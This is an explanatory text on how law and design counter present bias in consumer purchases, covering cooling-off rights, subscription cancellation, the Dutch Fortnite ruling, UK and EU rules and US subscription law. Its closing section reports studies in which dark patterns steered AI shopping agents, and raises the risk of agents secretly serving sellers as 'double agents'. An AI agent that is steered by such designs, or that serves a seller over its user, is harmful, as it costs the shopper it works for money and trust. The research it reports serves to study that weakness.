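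Laws more often let people cancel a purchase afterwards than make them wait before buying. People who buy online in the European Union or the United Kingdom can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. The United States has no such general right. Its federal three-day cancellation rule mainly covers sales made in people's homes or at temporary premises.

In the beta-delta model, neither sleeping on a purchase nor having the right to cancel it does much to counter present bias. The right to cancel helps more if the shopper was excited when she ordered, or if a deadline stopped her from comparing prices.

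In the coffee machine example, a deadline made it pointless to check the rival's price. With a right to cancel, the shopper can buy today, check tomorrow, and send the machine back if the rival is $20 cheaper. If returning it takes $3 worth of effort, she gains $17 half the time, or $4.50 on average after the $4 effort of checking. That is close to the $6 she would gain if the offer stayed open.

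Cooling-off rights apply automatically, but each buyer has to act to use them. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses that had to offer a cooling-off period and found that customers rarely used it. They may have been satisfied, or they may have forgotten or put off cancelling. A naive shopper may order more freely because she is sure she will send back whatever she doesn't like. Shops recover the cost of returns through higher prices, so careful shoppers also pay for them.

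### Extra steps at checkout

An extra step, such as typing in card details again, adds immediate effort to an immediate pleasure. Suppose the effort is equivalent to losing $3, and a group of shoppers with a β of 0.75 value the $40 dinner at between $30 and $40. All of them order if there is no extra step, but only those who value the dinner at more than $33 order if there is one.

If shoppers' values are spread evenly, the extra step prevents 30 of every 100 mistaken orders and saves those shoppers $255 in total. The other 70 order anyway and waste $210 worth of effort. The net gain is $45, which disappears if the step also delays 15 people who were right to order. Extra steps that work only by being tiresome are therefore a poor remedy.

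Protections work better if they take little effort and give people an easy way out. The psychologist David Grüning and colleagues studied an app that makes people wait a few seconds before it opens a distracting program and then asks if they still want it. Over six weeks, 280 users gave up on 36 percent of their attempts to open such programs. In a separate experiment, the option to back out had the largest effect, the wait also helped, and a message encouraging people to reflect did not. These users had installed the app themselves, so the study provides little evidence about people who are unaware of their own present bias. The effect may also be weaker for purchases such as dinner, which are harder to give up than a social media app.

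The British investment experiment is closer to shopping. Two of its three manipulative designs lost most of their effect once people reached an ordinary payment page. The page helped people whether or not they had asked for protection, and it only briefly delayed those it didn't help.

### Reminders and easier exits

Some of the best evidence for any remedy comes from large experiments at British banks, in which Michael Grubb and colleagues automatically enrolled customers in text alerts. The texts warned customers that they were about to pay an overdraft charge and could still avoid it. The alerts reduced charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 17 to 19 percent. Customers could have avoided more than half of overdrafts by using cheaper money they already had in savings or on a credit card, and the alerts achieved less than half of the possible saving.

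Automatic enrolment in overdraft alerts matters because customers who think they never overdraw would not sign up. Customers who do not need the alerts only have to glance at their phones. Alerts could also make current accounts more expensive for careful customers if banks had been using overdraft charges to keep those accounts cheap.

Someone who keeps putting off a cancellation needs an easier exit instead. If cancelling takes c dollars' worth of effort and each day of delay wastes w dollars, a naive member cancels today only if c is less than β × (c + w). This means that

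c < w × β / (1 − β)

A member with a β of 0.75 who wastes $1 a day and always expects to cancel tomorrow will keep putting it off if the effort of cancelling is equivalent to more than $3. A rule that reduced that effort from $15 to $5 would not help her at all, while one that reduced it to $2 would make her cancel the same day. Small reductions in effort may therefore do little for the people who procrastinate most. Making cancellation easier has no direct cost for unbiased members, although the seller may raise its prices.

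Another solution is to end a trial unless the customer agrees to continue. A customer who procrastinates then saves money. At the European newspaper, many people who stayed on after an automatically renewing trial did not read the paper, so this rule would have protected them. The drawback is that a naive reader who would enjoy the paper may keep putting off signing up.

### Telling people what they will pay

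The shopper who orders dinner already knows the price, so telling her again won't change how she weighs it. Disclosure is more likely to help when people overlook a cost or don't total it. When Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse showed payday borrowers how the fees on a loan would add up in dollars if they kept renewing it, those customers borrowed about 11 percent less over the next four months.

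The Credit CARD Act of 2009 limited several fees on American credit cards and required statements to show how much interest a customer would save by repaying within 36 months. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that the limits on fees saved customers about $11.9 billion a year, with no sign that lenders raised interest rates or lent less. The repayment information slightly increased the share of customers who paid the suggested amount, but not total repayments.

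This fits the theoretical case for limiting late penalties, since a limit protects a naive borrower whatever she believes about her self-control. But a limit can also take away a loan that someone without present bias would have used sensibly, while disclosure hardly inconveniences anyone.

### Spending limits and commitment tools

Limits imposed by companies or governments cover naive people, but they also restrict people who are merely short of cash. Modeling in the Indiana payday study suggested that a ban would leave borrowers worse off, while a limit on repeat borrowing might help by making them repay sooner, as they wanted to in the long run. A rule aimed at the step people postpone, in this case repayment, seems more promising than one that blocks the first loan.

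Voluntary limits are less restrictive but also less effective. In a Finnish trial with more than 4,000 online gamblers, Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues prompted some of them to set a deposit limit. The prompted gamblers were more likely to set one, but as a group they did not lose less money than the others. A gambler who is confident about her self-control can set a limit so high that she never reaches it.

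A commitment tool lets someone restrict or penalize her own later choices. In the Philippine study, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin found that offering people a savings account that locked up their money raised average balances by 81 percentage points over a year, relative to a group that got no offer. The gains came from the minority who accepted. In the experiment on postponing work, 59 percent of participants wanted to commit themselves when it was free, but few would pay even 25 cents to do so.

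Commitment can also backfire. Anett John offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings contract with regular instalments and let them choose their own penalty for missing one. The contract raised savings on average, but 55 percent of those who took it defaulted and paid the penalty. John's preferred explanation is that people chose penalties that were too small.

The dinner example shows how this can happen. The dinner is worth $32 and costs $40, and the shopper agrees to pay a penalty next month if she orders. Her β is 0.75, but she believes it is 0.78. She expects a $2 penalty to stop her, because she thinks she will weigh $32 against 0.78 × $42 = $32.76. When the evening comes, she weighs $32 against 0.75 × $42 = $31.50, orders, and loses $10 instead of $8. A $3 penalty would have stopped her. Fully naive shoppers avoid the extra $2 loss because they see no reason to sign up,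 and unbiased shoppers lose nothing by being offered the tool.

### The timers in Fortnite

Children are the clearest case of buyers who need protection but won't ask for it. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) applied this idea to Epic Games, which makes the online game Fortnite. Players can buy costumes and dances for their characters in the game's Item Shop, but these don't help them win.

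According to the ACM's *Decision of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2023), the game's shop showed timers that counted down 24 hours from midnight. When a timer ran out, some items disappeared, but others stayed on sale with a new timer. The game did not explain this, so a child could not tell which items would disappear.

The ACM judged the practice by its likely effect on children under 18. It pointed to the cartoon style and the Fortnite toys, and to a survey in which 27 percent of Dutch children had played the game in 2021. It argued that children are more inclined than adults to want immediate rewards and to buy on impulse because their brains are still developing. Younger Fortnite players also made more purchases.

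Another part of the argument is that parents often limit how long a child can play, so a child who sees a timer with a few hours left may have to decide before logging off. Fortnite also rewards quick decisions, and players may carry that habit into the shop. They pay in V-Bucks, a virtual currency, which makes the price in euros harder to see.

The argument about impulsivity fits the beta-delta model quite well. A child gets the costume immediately, and if she already has V-Bucks, she gives up only something she could have bought later. But the ACM did not measure present bias. Much of the research it cites is about fear of missing out and the wish to own something unique, which could also lead a child to buy a costume that arrived a week later. Younger players might also buy more because their parents pay. The finding that the timers misled children doesn't depend on which of these explanations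 is right.

The ACM fined Epic €1.125 million for two violations and ordered it to end a third. The ACM rejected Epic's objection in November 2024. Its *Epic's objection against fines and binding instruction in connection with Fortnite* lists the three practices as misleading timers, advertisements that directly urged children to buy, and unclear, complex offers that children had to judge under time pressure.

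On 14 January 2026, the District Court of Rotterdam upheld the ACM's decision on every point. It agreed that the regulator could judge the shop from children's perspective and order changes. The ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam* (2026) notes that Epic did not contest the finding about misleading timers or the size of the fines, so the court did not test either. Epic had already changed the game, and it could still appeal to the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal.

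### British rules on urgency

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out its view of timers and stock messages for adults in *Urgency and price reduction claims* (CMA, 2023). It considers a countdown misleading if the sale price continues after the countdown ends, and probably misleading if the same price returns a week later. It also considers a checkout timer misleading if it restarts when the shopper refreshes the page, and says this puts unfair pressure on her.

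The guidance also covers some statements that are literally true. A shop with five units in its warehouse may mislead shoppers by saying "Only 5 left" if more stock is on its way and they would get their orders anyway. The CMA accepts that honest claims can give shoppers useful information about special offers and current stock.

Enforcement has become stronger since then. In 2024, the discount website Wowcher promised the CMA it would change its countdown timers and marketing claims. It also agreed to give more than £4 million in credit to customers it had signed up to a paid membership through a pre-ticked box. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. In November 2025 it opened its first eight cases under these powers, including one into whether the furniture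 retailer Wayfair's time-limited sales ended when the company said they would.

The same law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, provides for reminders before subscriptions renew and for a new cooling-off period when a free trial turns into a paid contract. The government postponed these rules, which were due to start in spring 2026.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposal of 11 November 2026, numbered COM(2026) 1100, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to agree on a text before it becomes law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives two reasons for using a regulation: it would replace 27 national versions of the rules and allow the Commission to enforce the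 rules itself in some cases.

**False scarcity and dark patterns.** Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid online interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that similar wording already applies to online platforms, but the new article would cover every trader with an online interface. The proposal also lists practices that are always illegal. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) counts 62, including ten dark patterns, such as false low-stock claims and designs that make refusing look like a mistake. *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the proposal also targets fake countdowns. The Commission could add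 dark patterns to the list without a new law.

**Cancellation.** According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), a free trial could not become a paid subscription unless the customer actively accepted. Sellers would also have to send reminders before renewal and let people cancel online in a few clicks. This combination would help both people who forget to cancel and people who put it off. But in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of German experts' reactions, the law professor Christoph Busch warns that the acceptance rule covers only free trials, so a seller could avoid it by charging one euro. The European newspaper offered some readers such a trial for €0.99.

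Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor, or if the advertising uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are likely to cause harm if the seller knows with the same certainty that a customer is a minor or vulnerable. Sellers would not have to collect more data to find this out.

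These rules would probably not stop the restaurant from timing a $4 coupon for nine o'clock, when a customer usually gives in. Her order history is not sensitive data in this sense, and the restaurant does not know her β. The new definition of vulnerability adds circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" to age, disability and credulity, but ordinary present bias, with a β of 0.75, would hardly count. The impact assessment's preferred option included a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out.

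The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover for large cross-border violations. In coordinated cases, the maximum fine national authorities can impose would have to be at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation came into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers a short time to redesign so many websites.

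The first academic reactions are mostly favourable, with reservations about how the text would work. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the move to a regulation and the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. They object to the word "Digital" in the act's title because the act would also cover shops and doorstep sellers. They also think the Commission should be able to update the whole list of banned practices, not only the digital ones, because unfair selling changes offline too.

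Earlier in the year, the DSA Observatory (2026) had proposed going further, by having the law state explicitly that a trader who exploits digital vulnerability breaches its duty of professional diligence. This would have brought adults closer to the protection that the ACM gave children.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that the proposal leaves too much to users. It would require companies to let people turn off addictive features such as autoplay, but the Commission considered and rejected having them off by default. The theory supports this complaint. A naive user expects to stop after one more video and sees no reason to look for the switch, so an off switch mainly helps sophisticated users. Having these features off by default would help both groups, and anyone who enjoys autoplay could quickly turn it on.

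### Subscriptions in the United States

American federal law on online subscriptions rests mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires sellers to state the terms clearly, get customers' informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer regulator, adopted a more detailed "click-to-cancel" rule that would have made canceling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic effects. State laws fill some of the gap; California, for example, requires annual reminders.

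The 2010 law was still strong enough to support the FTC's case against Amazon. The agency sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon had signed up millions of people for Prime subscriptions without proper consent and had made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, the cancellation process had four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and Amazon staff called it "Iliad" after Homer's epic. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing, with $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

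Prime cost $14.99 a month, or about 50 cents a day. By the formula for cancelling, a naive subscriber with a β of 0.75 puts it off if it takes more than $1.50 worth of effort. Small obstacles, such as six clicks, can therefore keep her paying for a long time. The FTC did not have to show that customers were present-biased, and the same obstacles would also keep busy or confused customers subscribed.

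### False statements and true ones

Most of these rules work best against lies. A regulator can prove that a countdown timer is false by checking whether the offer continues after it reaches zero, and deception is harmful under nearly every account of harm. Truthful offers that rely on a buyer's weakness are harder to define, and the law covers them only in particular situations.

| Rule | False timers and stock claims | True but exploitative offers |
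|---|---|---|
| CMA guidance | Yes | Only if a true statement gives a false impression or the pressure is unfair |
| Dutch decision on Fortnite | Yes | Yes, for unclear offers to children under time pressure |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Yes | Some: manipulative interfaces, trials that renew silently, and some targeting of minors and vulnerable people |
| US subscription law | Only if they mislead people about the subscription's terms | Some: subscriptions without proper consent or a simple way to cancel |

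An honest one-hour offer on the coffee machine would usually be legal under all four, although it can leave a shopper $6 worse off on average. Letting an adult pay next month for a treat she would have refused last week would usually be legal too. Banning such credit would also take it away from people who use it well. A right to cancel and a limit on penalties protect buyers without anyone having to decide whether a particular offer was exploitative.

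### Letting an AI agent do the shopping

Some shoppers can now avoid the sales page by asking an AI agent to buy for them. Hunger doesn't affect an agent's choices, and comparing prices takes it very little effort. If it can check the rival's price within seconds, a one-hour timer no longer stops the comparison. The shopper gets the full $10 average saving on the coffee machine, minus the cost of running the agent.

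Whether an agent protects a consumer from her present bias depends on when she gives it instructions. If she tells it on Sunday to order only groceries that week, it follows her plan, but if she waits until Friday evening and asks it to get her some dinner, it helps her break that plan more efficiently than she could on her own.

Dolejš reports that the Digital Fairness Act would require people to choose one of three settings when they first use a shopping agent. The agent could ask them to confirm every purchase, ask only about some, such as those above a certain price, or buy without asking. They could change the setting at any time. Confirming every purchase prevents unwanted orders, but it also exposes the shopper to temptation again. A setting she can change immediately also can't bind her. A sophisticated shopper might prefer one that takes a day to loosen. An unbiased shopper would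 lose a little flexibility by choosing that setting, and a naive shopper probably never would choose it.

Dark patterns can also manipulate agents. In 2025, Devin Ersoy and colleagues put web agents on test sites with a single dark pattern, which worked 41 percent of the time on average. Phil Cuvin, Hao Zhu and Diyi Yang ran a larger test later that year, in which dark patterns steered agents to the outcome the design favoured in over 70 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for people. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible. These averages cover many kinds of design, so they are only a rough guide to how agents respond to a timer or a stock message alone.

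An agent has no immediate pleasure to give in to, but those results don't require present bias. Many dark patterns work through attention or misleading wording, and an agent trying to finish a task may take the most prominent route through a page. Agents also don't always use their ability to compare. In a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built in 2025, agents favoured the first offer they received so strongly that a quick reply gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. A seller would not need a deadline to stop such agents from searching.

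All three tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the rates may now be quite different. A shopper also has to trust whoever supplies the agent. According to Dolejš, Busch says that the proposed disclosure duties should keep agents from becoming "double agents", which seem to serve the shopper but also serve a seller. An agent that earns commission on every purchase has the same incentive to sell as a shop's own software, and it knows more about the shopper's plans.
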